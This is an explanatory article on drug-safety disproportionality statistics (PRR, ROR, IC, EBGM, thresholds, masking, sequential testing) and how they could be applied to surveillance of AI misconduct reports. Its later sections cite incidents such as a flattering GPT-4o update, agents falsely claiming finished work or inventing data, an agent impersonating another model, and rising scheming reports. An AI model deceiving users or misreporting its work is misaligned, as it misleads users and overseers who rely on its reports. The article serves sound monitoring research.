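A second family of methods is Bayesian. Each starts with a prior estimate of the ratio, made before looking at the drug in question, and updates it with the reports. The more reports there are, the less the prior estimate affects the result. The update pulls extreme ratios based on small counts toward 1, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's database, uses a measure called the information component (IC). It compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, E. Drug A has 0.2% of all the reports in the database, so it should have 0.2% of the 1,020 reports of liver failure:

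E = (a + b)(a + c)/N = (1,000 × 1,020)/500,000 = 2.04

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)] = log₂(20.5/2.54) ≈ 3.0

Because the logarithm has base 2, an IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 3 about eight times as many. Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts shrinks their ratio toward 1. For Drug A, this lowers the ratio only from 9.8 to 8.1. Drug B had one report when 0.2 were expected, so its ratio falls from 5.0 to 2.1 (an IC of 1.1).

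The lower end of the interval for the IC is approximately IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2). It comes to 2.3 for Drug A and −2.7 for Drug B.

FDA staff have long used a related measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), whose starting belief comes from the database itself. The software calculates the ratio of observed to expected reports for every drug-event pair and fits a distribution to all those ratios. The distribution allows for a large group of pairs with ratios near or below 1 and a smaller, more scattered group with some very high ratios. The software then combines this distribution with one pair's counts to get a range of plausible ratios for that pair. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the range, and the EB05 is the value that the true ratio exceeds with 95% probability.

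Suppose the fitted distribution puts a third of all pairs in a scattered group (a gamma distribution with shape 0.2 and rate 0.1) and two-thirds in a compact one (shape 2, rate 4), which makes the average ratio 1. Drug A's EBGM is then 9.2 and its EB05 is 6.3. Drug B's EBGM is 1.0, down from a ratio of 5 based on one report. The same counts would give somewhat different results in another database because the fitted distribution would differ.

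Shrinkage is little help in judging a weak association with plenty of reports. Drug C, for example, is compared against the same comparator and has 20,000 reports, 60 of which mention liver failure.

| Measure | Drug A (20 of 1,000) | Drug B (1 of 100) | Drug C (60 of 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reports | 2.0 | 0.2 | 40.8 |
| PRR | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| ROR (95% interval) | 10.2 (6.5 to 15.9) | 5.0 (0.7 to 36) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) |
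| IC (lower bound) | 3.0 (2.3) | 1.1 (−2.7) | 0.5 (0.1) |
| EBGM (EB05) | 9.2 (6.3) | 1.0 (0.2) | 1.4 (1.1) |

### Thresholds in use

The European rule flags a pair when the lower bound of the ROR is above 1 and the pair has at least three reports for substances under additional monitoring, which are mostly newer drugs, or five for all others (Candore 2016, *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*). Reviewers can then filter the results to events on an EMA list of medically important terms.

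Uppsala's criterion is an IC with a lower bound above 0, according to *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib*. The usual cut-off for the FDA's measure is an EB05 of 2, which *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations* also uses. Many academic studies add an older rule that requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the whole table departs from what chance would produce. It is 159 for Drug A, 3.2 for Drug B and 9.4 for Drug C.

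| Rule | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe: lower bound of ROR above 1, at least 3 or 5 reports | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Uppsala: lower bound of IC above 0 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| FDA measure: EB05 of at least 2 | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Older PRR rule | Flag | No flag | No flag |

All four rules agree on Drug A, which has a large excess and a fair number of reports, and on Drug B, which has almost no evidence. They disagree on Drug C because its excess, though almost certainly not due to sampling chance, is small. A rule that requires a doubling will never flag it, however many reports arrive.

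### Why Europe raises the count and not the ratio

A rule that requires only that the lower bound of a 95% interval exceed 1 will flag roughly 2.5% of unrelated pairs by chance, provided the counts are large enough for the formula to hold. Out of 500,000 unrelated pairs, that would be about 12,500 false alarms. An agency that cannot review so many has to make its rule stricter by requiring either a higher ratio or more reports.

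EMA chose to require more reports because the size of the reporting ratio carries some information about the size of the risk. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) describes a comparison of PRRs for a set of known reactions with the risks estimated in epidemiological studies. The two were correlated, even before the reactions were publicly known. A rule that requires a high ratio therefore tends to discard drugs that raise a risk modestly. That can be a serious loss, because a drug that raises the risk of heart attack by half may harm more people than one that multiplies the risk of a very rare disease by ten.

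A minimum count also prevents an error that the confidence interval does not. If a drug is expected to have only 0.01 reports of a very rare event, a single report gives a ratio of about 100 with a lower bound near 14. That report would easily pass the test that Drug B's lone report of a more common event failed, but the minimum count excludes it. Uppsala's rule has no explicit minimum, but shrinkage has the same effect because it keeps the lower bound of the IC below 0 when there are only one or two reports, no matter how rare the event is.

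The measurements support EMA's choice. Candore found that raising the lower bound above 1 lost an appreciable number of true reactions and removed few false alarms, whereas raising the minimum count removed more false alarms and lost fewer true reactions. In an earlier test on EudraVigilance, raising the minimum from three to five cut false alarms by 25% but lost 12% of the true signals that the statistics would have caught early. That loss is presumably why EMA keeps the lower minimum for drugs under additional monitoring. EMA also notes that flags become less likely to be real the longer a drug has been on the market, so extra effort is most useful in the early years.

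### How often the flags are right

Researchers test a screening rule against a reference set, which is a list of reactions already known to be real. They run the rule over old reports and calculate the proportion of known reactions it flagged (its sensitivity) and the proportion of its flags that matched a known reaction (its precision, or positive predictive value). The usual reference set comes from the official product information of drugs approved for the whole EU, with each listed reaction translated into MedDRA terms.

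The most thorough comparison came from PROTECT, a five-year European research programme of regulators, companies and universities. Its researchers tested 15 rules built on five statistics, using 220 drugs and seven databases. Four of the databases belonged to companies, one to a national regulator and two to international bodies. The researchers recalculated the flags month by month and compared them with the reference set. No rule had both the highest sensitivity and the highest precision, and changing the threshold altered the results far more than changing the statistic did. EMA's *PROTECT* (2016) concludes that an agency may as well choose its statistic for ease of use and interpretation. An organisation would therefore probably gain more from debating its threshold than from debating whether to use the IC or the ROR.

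Candore's figures for EudraVigilance look very different from the later ones by Candore and colleagues, although both apply the European rule. The later figures given here count only serious reports.

| Reference set | Minimum count | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candore | 3 | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| Candore | 5 | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Candore and colleagues, all listed reactions | 3 | 12.0% | 9.9% |
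| Candore and colleagues, all listed reactions | 5 | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Candore and colleagues, post-marketing reactions only | 3 | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| Candore and colleagues, post-marketing reactions only | 5 | 25.3% | 4.2% |

Much of the gap in sensitivity comes from the choice of denominator. Candore and colleagues started from 37,154 listed reactions, but only 7,222 had at least one serious report in EudraVigilance, so no statistical test of those reports could detect the rest. With a minimum of five reports, the rule flagged 4,028 known reactions, which is 11% of the full list but 56% of those with a serious report. A screening system's sensitivity therefore means little without its denominator, and EMA advises using such figures only to compare methods on the same database at the same time.

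The post-marketing rows are the most relevant, since trials had already revealed most of the other reactions. With a minimum of five, the rule produced 16,083 flags, and 682 of them, or about one in 24, matched a post-marketing reaction. Lowering the minimum to three added 8,228 flags but only 59 more reactions, or about 139 flags for each. Whether the lower minimum is worthwhile depends on how long a reviewer takes to dismiss a flag and how serious the missed reactions would be.

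The researchers count a flag as false if the event is missing from the product information. This understates precision somewhat, because a reaction that nobody has recognised yet would be missing too. Some reactions may also have entered the product information only after a statistical flag drew attention to them, which would inflate the measured precision.

Candore and colleagues also tested whether non-serious reports help. EU law has required companies and regulators to send all of these reports to EudraVigilance since November 2017. Adding them to the serious reports, with a minimum of five reports, produced 956 more flags and found 115 more known reactions, a gain of about 3%. Precision stayed at 13.6%. Screening the non-serious reports alone raised precision to 41.4% but found only 519 known reactions.

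Speed also matters, because a flag is useless once everyone knows about the reaction. Researchers measure the time gained from the first statistical flag to the date when the agency took up the problem through its existing methods. In the earlier EudraVigilance test, raising the minimum count from three to five shortened this lead only slightly. According to EMA's guidance, statistics have caught many reactions before other methods did, but not reactions of every type. This is partly why reviewers also look at certain serious events regardless of the statistics.

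Candore compared EMA's older screening method with its replacement, which combined the statistics with clinical criteria. The new method highlighted 74,707 pairs, 44% fewer than the old one's 134,396, which clearly reduced the work. Validated signals rose from three to seven, but chance could easily produce that difference, so it doesn't show that the new method finds more. Reviewers still had more than 10,000 highlighted pairs for each validated signal, probably in part because most flagged reactions that are real are already known and so rarely count as signals.

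PROTECT tested two further refinements. Grouping related MedDRA terms before screening brought no overall benefit over counting one preferred term at a time, according to the Innovative Medicines Initiative. Calculating the ratio separately within subgroups, such as age bands or regions, improved both sensitivity and precision in large databases, but EMA warns that a small database may not benefit because each subgroup would contain too few reports. EMA also divides the ROR among children by the ROR among everyone else, so that reviewers can concentrate on events that stand out more in children. If a drug's ROR for seizures is 12 in children and 3 in adults, the relative ROR is 4.

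### Masking by another drug

The comparator supplies the expected share, so a problem with it distorts the result for every drug. Masking occurs when the comparator contains so many reports of an event that a real excess for a drug goes undetected.

Suppose Drug D has 2,000 reports, 6 of them for liver failure, and the comparator again has 499,000 reports, 1,000 of them for liver failure. Drug D's ROR is 1.5 with a lower bound of 0.7, so no rule flags it. Now suppose that a single old drug, well known for liver failure, accounts for 2,000 of the comparator's reports and 800 of its liver failures. Removing that drug leaves 200 liver failures among 497,000 reports. Drug D's ROR rises to 7.5 with a lower bound of 3.3, and the European rule flags it.

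The remedy is to repeat the calculation without the dominant drug. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* shows how this works with a small comparator. The study compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, and methylphenidate supplied 51.3% of the reports. When the researchers made methylphenidate the sole comparator, the signals for the other drugs grew 4.8-fold, so the original design had partly hidden them. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal when they compared it with all children's reports in the FDA's database, which suggests that masking had not hidden one.

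Masking seems to be uncommon in large databases, where one drug rarely accounts for most reports of an event, and it mainly affects events that people rarely report. A narrow comparison group can make masking a problem again. EMA notes that an analysis limited to patients who mostly take one class of drugs may miss a harm that the whole class causes, and suggests also analysing the full database.

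### Publicity and the first years on the market

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity or a warning rather than by more harm. Suppose Drug E has 1,000 reports, of which 2 mention liver failure, exactly as many as expected. A newspaper story about liver failure on Drug E then prompts 18 patients and doctors to report cases they would not otherwise have reported. Drug E now has 20 reports of liver failure out of 1,018, and its ROR is 10.0. Its table is almost identical to Drug A's, so no calculation on the four cells can distinguish the two drugs.

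These 18 people may all have had liver failure. But the publicity changed the proportion of cases that reached the regulator for this drug and event, while reporting of everything else stayed the same. A reviewer can look for this by recalculating the ratio with only the reports received before the story, or by checking whether the events happened before it. Court cases have a similar effect, because lawyers may submit large batches of reports about one drug and one injury. EMA leaves litigation reports out of the ROR calculation but still reads them when it evaluates a signal.

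Publicity about a drug in general distorts the ratio less. If a news story doubled Drug E's reports of every event, liver failure would keep the same share of them and the ratio would not change. For this reason, EMA considers changes in the ratio over time less vulnerable to general publicity or a rise in use than changes in the raw number of reports.

New drugs also attract many reports in their first years, partly because the number of users is climbing and partly because doctors are more likely to report a reaction to something unfamiliar. Reporting often falls once the drug becomes routine. This is the Weber effect, named after a physician who described it for anti-inflammatory drugs in the 1980s, although later analyses of US reports have not found it for many newer drugs. A rule based on monthly counts could flag nearly every successful launch. Using the ratio reduces this problem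 but doesn't remove it. New users have had time to develop only fast-acting reactions, so a new drug's reports will include a large share of allergic rashes and a small share of slow liver injuries.

Monitoring report counts remains useful for harms that begin partway through a drug's life, such as a contaminated batch or a new pattern of abuse. EMA describes the simplest method, comparing the latest count with earlier ones. It also notes that counts can jump for reasons other than a new harm, such as seasonal use of vaccines, clusters of cases from published articles and duplicate reports. It acknowledges that researchers have done little to measure how well these methods work.

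### When the illness causes the event

Patients who take a drug differ from other patients, most obviously in having the illness it treats. A drug for rheumatoid arthritis will have many reports of joint swelling, so its ROR for that event will be high compared with blood pressure pills and antibiotics. The illness explains the excess, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

Comparing only patients with the same illness removes much of this bias. *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib* compares each of two arthritis drugs with all other reports in which rheumatoid arthritis was the reason for treatment, so swollen joints appear in both groups. Symptoms of the disease may still produce a positive result on their own, because doctors tend to keep newer drugs for patients who have failed on older ones, and users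 of a new drug may therefore be sicker than others with the same disease. The study's claim that symptoms cannot do this is slightly too strong.

Making the comparator more like the drug's own patients reduces confounding but increases the risk of masking. If every arthritis drug in the comparator damaged the liver, an arthritis-only comparison would show nothing unusual about any of them. No single comparator avoids both errors, so careful reviewers use at least two and explain why the results differ.

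### Papers built on public databases

Anyone can download the FDA's adverse event reports and run the calculations in minutes. Journals now publish large numbers of studies that screen one drug against every event in the database and list whatever crosses the threshold. Many of these studies add little. Testing a drug against 1,000 common events that it doesn't affect should produce about 25 flags by chance, and the biases above will add more. A paper can also report a reaction as new when it has been on the label for years, or treat a reporting ratio as a measure of risk.

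Some papers apply several statistics at once to make the result look more robust. *Post-marketing safety surveillance and signal characterization of the novel dissociative steroid Vamorolone* requires a drug-event pair to meet four criteria, based on the ROR, PRR, IC and EBGM, on the ground that agreement makes a flag more specific. This test is stricter than the ROR alone, but all four statistics use the same four cells of the same table, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies. Stimulated reporting, for example, would raise all four. In practice the strictest criterion usually decides the outcome, and the other three add little.

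The criteria also vary between studies. The paper on tofacitinib and upadacitinib requires a positive lower bound for the IC and at least one of three other criteria. Drug C, with 60 reports and a ratio of 1.5, would meet these criteria but fail the Vamorolone study's test. It would also fail the test in *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*, which requires a ROR with a lower bound above 1 and a PRR of at least 2. That paper notes that there is no universally accepted standard for signal detection. Each set of criteria is defensible, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the data can create or remove a signal.

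READUS-PV, a guideline that specialists published in 2024, is meant to improve how papers report disproportionality analyses. Its 14 items cover what a paper should include so that readers can see how the researchers defined the drug, the event and the comparator, which threshold they used, and how far the results support their conclusions. The guideline's developers consider the method valuable when researchers combine it with a clinical review of the individual cases, which many quick papers omit. Following the guideline should make a weak study easier to recognise, but readers still could not see how many comparators the researchers tried before settling on the one they reported. To show that, the researchers would have to register their plan before opening the database.

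## Applying the same test to reports about AI models

The two-by-two table would work just as well with an AI model in place of the drug and a kind of misconduct in place of liver failure. Whether the result means anything depends on what counts as one product, what counts as one event, and which other products are used to calculate the expected share. All three are harder to decide for AI than for medicines.

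### What counts as one product

A drug's active substance usually stays the same for decades. A language model reaches its users together with a system prompt, tools and permissions, and software that controls when the model runs. Any of these can cause misbehavior, so the "drug" can be defined as the model alone or as the model combined with some or all of the other parts.

| Level | Advantage | Drawback |
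|---|---|---|
| Model family (every version sold under one name) | Many reports | Dilutes a fault that only one version has |
| Exact version | Isolates the effect of an update | Few reports and a short life |
| Version plus system prompt and tools | Matches what the user had | Fewer reports still, and outsiders rarely know the details |

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluated system" for whatever people report on, such as ChatGPT, a note-taking product for doctors, or a loan algorithm that several banks share. It also describes a case in which the exact version mattered. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. Users complained that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines, and OpenAI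 withdrew the update about a week later. A database that filed every complaint under "GPT-4o" would have mixed reports about that version with almost a year of reports about earlier ones.

Public data rarely identify the product this precisely. To find duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts for 20 names, including models (Gemini), products that can run on other companies' models (Cursor), companies (Anthropic) and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. These names are good enough for finding duplicates, but they could not serve as the rows of a two-by-two table, because one incident could belong to OpenClaw, Claude and Anthropic at once.

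Model versions also change quickly. The same researchers list nine models that four developers released between November 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after about three months. If the 698 incidents were spread evenly over those nine models and the 17 types of action the researchers searched for, each pairing of model and action would have fewer than five, which is below Europe's usual minimum for a flag. Real incidents cluster, so common faults would pass the minimum, but rare ones, such as a model copying out data, mostly would not. Those rare faults may matter more to a developer with a misalignment commitment.

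One remedy is a Bayesian method that starts a new version's estimate at its family's ratio instead of at 1, then adjusts it as new reports arrive. This method responds more slowly when an update introduces a fault that the family never had, as the GPT-4o update seems to have done, so a developer would also need to run the test on the version alone.

### What counts as one event

The 17 types of action include "fabricate", "hallucinate" and "lie" separately. A coder could put the same false statement under any of them, depending on what the coder believes about the model's aim. Under the drug coders' rule against adding a diagnosis, the coder would record only the behavior, for example "stated that a task was complete when it was not".

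Even that definition leaves some hard cases. One assistant in the study reported results from trading simulations it had never run, and an agent kept claiming to have fixed a dashboard and invented data to make the repair look real. Both clearly count. For months, xAI's model Grok described a nonexistent review queue for edits to an online encyclopedia. The narrow code excludes this because the false claim was about work in progress. It also excludes an agent that pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model, because that agent made no claim about a task. A broader code, "false statement about its own activity or identity", would include all four. A developer who records narrow codes can group them later, but the narrow categories cannot be recovered from a broad code.

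### Which models to compare with

Drug regulators can compare a drug with thousands of other substances. A few developers account for most use of language models, so there is no similarly large, mixed background for comparison, and the choice of comparator determines what is being tested. Comparing a model with other developers' models shows whether it stands out from its rivals. Comparing it with its previous version shows whether an update made things worse. Comparing the same version with different tools helps to show whether the tools are responsible. Each comparison should be limited to similar work, because a model used mainly for programming has more opportunities to delete files and will therefore have more reports of deleted files.

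The available data limit the choice further. Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of organisation that could collect reports: the developer, a business customer and an outside body. The developer knows how often people use its own models but does not see complaints about its rivals' models. An outside body can collect posts about everyone's models but does not know how often each is used. A large customer may be better able than either to answer a narrow question. A hospital that tried two AI note-taking products on similar wards would know how many notes each wrote and how many complaints each received, though the numbers would be small.

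### A worked example

Suppose an outside body has coded 10,000 reports about AI models, of which 1,000 concern an invented Model M. The developers later disclose how many sessions their models had during the period the reports cover.

| | False claims of finished work | All reports | Sessions | False-claim reports per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 40 | 1,000 | 80 million | 0.5 |
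| All other models | 90 | 9,000 | 180 million | 0.5 |

Per session, users report false claims by M exactly as often as false claims by the other models. But M draws only 12.5 reports of all kinds per million sessions and the others draw 50, so false claims make up 4% of M's reports and 1% of the others'. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore 4, and the reporting odds ratio is 4.1, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.0. The European rule would easily flag M. If M really has fewer other faults, the ratio makes its developer look worse for having fixed them.

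M's total could also be low because its customers are mainly companies whose staff are not free to complain in public. If M's users report every kind of fault a quarter as often as other users do, then M makes false claims four times as often as its rivals, the ratio of 4 is right, and the equal rates are misleading. Drug regulators use the ratio partly because it cancels out such differences in people's willingness to report.

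The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. The developers could find out by drawing random sessions with similar tasks and checking the models' claims against what the models did. If M made false claims in 4 of every 1,000 such sessions and the other models in 1 of every 1,000, then a sample of 5,000 sessions from M and 5,000 from the others should contain about 20 cases from M and 5 from the others.

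If the other models get worse, so that 360 of their 9,000 reports concern false claims, M's ratio falls to 1 and the European rule no longer flags it, even though M still has 40 reports among 1,000 and the same number of sessions. This is masking, but the usual remedy of removing one product and recalculating would not work, because the fault is spread across the whole comparator group. The assumption that most products do not cause the event may be false for language models, because developers train them in similar ways on similar text. A fault that all models share can be detected only from an absolute rate or by comparison with a fixed reference, such as last year's models.

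The small number of models can also inflate the ratio. Suppose one rival accounts for 60 of the original 90 reports of false claims and then eliminates the problem. The other models now have 30 such reports among 8,940, and M's ratio rises from 4 to about 12 even though M hasn't changed. If a developer's commitment depended on the ratio alone, a competitor's improvement to its own product could trigger it.

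### Measuring how much a model is used

Sessions are a rough unit of exposure, because one session may be a single question and another a six-hour programming job. If M's sessions average 20 actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and the other models' sessions average 5, M has 25 reports of false claims per billion actions and the others have 100. Based on the same 40 reports, M looks four times worse than the other models by share of reports, equal per session, and four times better per action.

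Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the ideal denominator as the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. For false claims, this would be the number of sessions in which a user set a task that could fail. Developers could estimate that number from their logs. Anthropic's Clio system already groups chat transcripts by topic and labels the groups automatically, and a similar tool could count sessions by type of task.

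A developer can also get the numerator from logs by running a classifier over a sample of sessions and counting the false claims it finds. This count does not depend on whether users notice the claims or newspapers write about them. As with the scoring of social media posts, though, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than real cases when the real cases are rare. Suppose 100 sessions in a million contain a false claim, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 80 real cases and 1,000 mistaken ones. If the true number then doubled, the total would rise only from about 1,080 to 1,160, which is easy to dismiss as noise. People have to check a sample of the flagged sessions to estimate how many contain false claims. When the developer updates the classifier, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a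 while, or the update may look like a change in the model.

### Reading the 4.9-fold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 scheming-related incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise in about four months. A drug assessor who saw such a jump would look for ordinary explanations before concluding that the product had become more dangerous.

Chance does not explain the increase. The researchers compared daily counts from the first and last months, each 32 days long in their data. Their test statistic was 1,017 out of a possible 1,024, which means that almost any day in the last month had more incidents than almost any day in the first. The test assumes that the days are independent, which waves of posting would violate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

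The researchers also measured how much related discussion grew. Posts that passed their first filter rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise in incidents by 1.7 gives a 2.9-fold rise in the share of posts passing the first filter that counted as incidents, from 0.2% to 0.6%. This is much like a reporting ratio with the first month as the comparator. It adjusts for more people talking about AI misconduct, but not for more people using agents.

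**Growth in use.** If use of AI agents tripled between the two months, that alone would account for the remaining 2.9-fold rise. The study has no figures for use. OpenClaw was released in November 2025, so it can have contributed little or nothing to the first month. An assessor would repeat the comparison using only products that were available throughout, and ask the developers how many agent sessions each product had.

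Publicity can prompt people to report other cases, as in stimulated reporting of drug reactions. The email deletion that produced 112 posts and the agent's public attack on a software maintainer both happened in the last month. Deduplication reduces each to a single incident, but it does not remove the separate cases that people posted because they had read about these two. An assessor could check whether those cases happened before the publicity.

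The study's cut-off required clear evidence. Coding agents leave a record of every command, which a user can easily photograph, but a chatbot's lie may leave no proof that it was a lie. A shift from chatbots to agents could therefore raise the share of posts that reach the cut-off even if misconduct were no more common.

**Changes in who posts.** Technology professionals are already over-represented on X, and a growing share of them may have started using agents at work or taking an interest in AI safety. An assessor could check whether the extra incidents came from new posters. The researchers removed usernames for privacy, which makes this check harder for anyone using the data without them.

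Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts from every month, so a change of scoring model can't explain the rise. The researchers list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' propensities as possible causes. They acknowledge that their method cannot reliably track propensity over time, which seems right. The rise is large enough to justify asking developers for exposure data, but it is poor evidence that models have become less aligned.

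### Checking every week without too many false alarms

A developer would run its test repeatedly as data accumulate. If it runs an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each of 50 equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%. Vaccine monitoring has the same problem because investigators want to look at the data every week.

Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain the method that the US Vaccine Safety Datalink uses, the maximized sequential probability ratio test. Let c be the number of events so far and μ the number expected at normal risk, given how many people have had the vaccine. Whenever c is greater than μ, the investigators calculate

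LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the data fit the best-fitting raised risk than the normal risk. Statisticians raise an alarm if the ratio reaches a critical value, which they choose so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5%, however often they check the data. If μ reaches a preset limit first, monitoring ends without an alarm.

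Suppose the previous version of Model M drew 0.5 reports of false claims per million sessions. The new version has 4 million sessions a week, so its developer expects two reports a week. The developer plans to monitor until the expected total reaches 20 reports and requires at least three actual reports before any alarm. Kulldorff and Silva's critical value for this design is 3.29.

| Week | Expected so far | Received so far | Log-likelihood ratio |
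|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 8 | 17 | 3.81 |

The alarm comes in week 4. An ordinary test would have given one in week 3, because the chance of 12 or more reports when 6 are expected is about 2%. This test takes a week longer because it corrects for repeated looks at the data.

As in the European rule, the minimum of three reports stops a single early report from raising an alarm. Forbidding very early alarms also lets the statisticians lower the critical value for later ones. If the risk has truly doubled, this raises the chance of detecting it from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortens the average wait. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six events.

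Smaller increases are much harder to catch. If the true risk is 1.5 times normal, the same design detects the increase only 49% of the time. Extending the limit from 20 expected reports to 50 raises the detection rate to 83%. But at two expected reports a week, reaching that limit would take 25 weeks, and M's developer may have replaced the version by then.

The test assumes that the expected number is correct. The Datalink can supply this number because it uses electronic health records, which show how many people received a vaccine and which of them later fell ill, whether or not anyone reported the illness. An AI developer would get the closest equivalent by counting events in its logs. If it uses user complaints instead, a newspaper story can prompt enough of them to trigger the alarm, because the critical value corrects only for repeated testing.

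*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents sequential tests that use the reports themselves to detect whether one group of people suffers more harm than others from the same system. The tests compare the group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, so they require data on who uses the system but not on how many people were harmed. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its members are at most b times as likely as the average user to report a harm when one occurs, then the group's risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, with β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

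One of the tests works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money for each group and bets on every new report that the sender will belong to that group. If the group is not over-represented, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance that the unit ever grows 290-fold, which would trigger an alarm, is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the test runs.

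The researchers applied this to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. The researchers ran this analysis in retrospect, already knowing which side effect to look for. They also had to estimate each group's size by multiplying its age share by its sex share.

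A developer could apply the test to model versions instead of groups of people. If a new version handles 30% of sessions but receives 60% of the reports of false claims, β is 2. If its users are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report such a claim, the new version makes them at least 1.6 times as often as the average session. The developer needs no data from rivals, and publicity about the product as a whole cancels out because it affects every version. A headline naming the new version would not cancel out, so the allowance for b would have to cover it. The test also assumes that reports arrive independently, which is untrue when a story goes viral.

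### Sorting incidents into phases

Outsiders who lack the exposure data to calculate rates might make a cruder judgment instead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used broad phases such as acceleration and decline to decide on measures when case counts were unreliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to types of AI incident, with six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion without effective controls, endemic and unmitigated (a steady high rate), endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. It suggests responses for each phase, from simple monitoring to audits. A type of incident can return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

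To assign a phase, the researchers correct monthly incident counts for late reports and, where they can, adjust for exposure and media attention. They then measure how far each month lies from the average and whether the last three months show a rising trend. Fixed rules determine the phase from these two measures. For example, they classify a clear upward trend as rapid expansion and a high level without one as endemic and unmitigated.

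Self-driving cars let the researchers check the method, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. The AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 and none at all in 57% of the months. Its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123 with the official collisions, and allowing for reporting delays of up to six months did not help much. The researchers also assigned phases separately from each source. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%, so kappa was 0.062. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although the stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.)

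Publicity explains at least some of the mismatch. When Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023, its officially reported collisions fell to almost zero, but the media-based series rose because journalists were writing about the suspension.

The mileage figures show why exposure matters. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California while the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat, and the rate per mile fell slightly. The researchers conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. Their data are compatible with this, but the decline in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.274). The incidents also come from several places, while the miles were all driven in California.

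The researchers think statistical pipelines like theirs cannot determine phases alone, and recommend that panels of experts do so with the statistics as one input. Their evidence against the automatic method is stronger than their evidence for the panel, whose reasoning they demonstrated themselves. Using the media reports, they set aside Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car, concentrated on California, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. But they had access to the official record, and they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which is part of what a safety monitor needs to find out. A better test would give the media reports to experts who had not seen the official figures.

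There is no official record for deepfakes, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had starred eight deepfake tools. They found that incidents, adjusted for this estimate and for media attention, rose sharply in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. The finding held when they changed many of the settings, but every version used the same stars, which measure programmers' interest in a tool and not how many fakes people make with it. Anyone tracking agent misbehavior from outside would have much the same problem. GitHub stars are available for OpenClaw, but not for an agent that a company sells as a closed product.

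People can also repeat phase labels without the evidence behind them. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in a blog post, and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". People could repeat a public statement that AI sabotage had entered "rapid expansion" just as quickly, without the caveat about exposure.

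### What a statistical flag can trigger

A threshold of this kind is well suited to starting a review, because the developer can write it down before any reports arrive and someone outside the company can check whether the numbers crossed it. The rule would have to specify the product level, the event code, the source of exposure, the minimum count and how often the developer will check the numbers. It should also include both a ratio and an absolute rate, since the ratio misses a fault that all models share and the rate misses a fault that a model's users seldom report. For Model M, the rule might require a named team to start reading transcripts within five working days if either figure crossed its threshold.

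Reviewers should give little weight to the absence of a flag, because masking or a shortage of reports can hide a real fault. They therefore need other ways to open a case, including some that require only one report.

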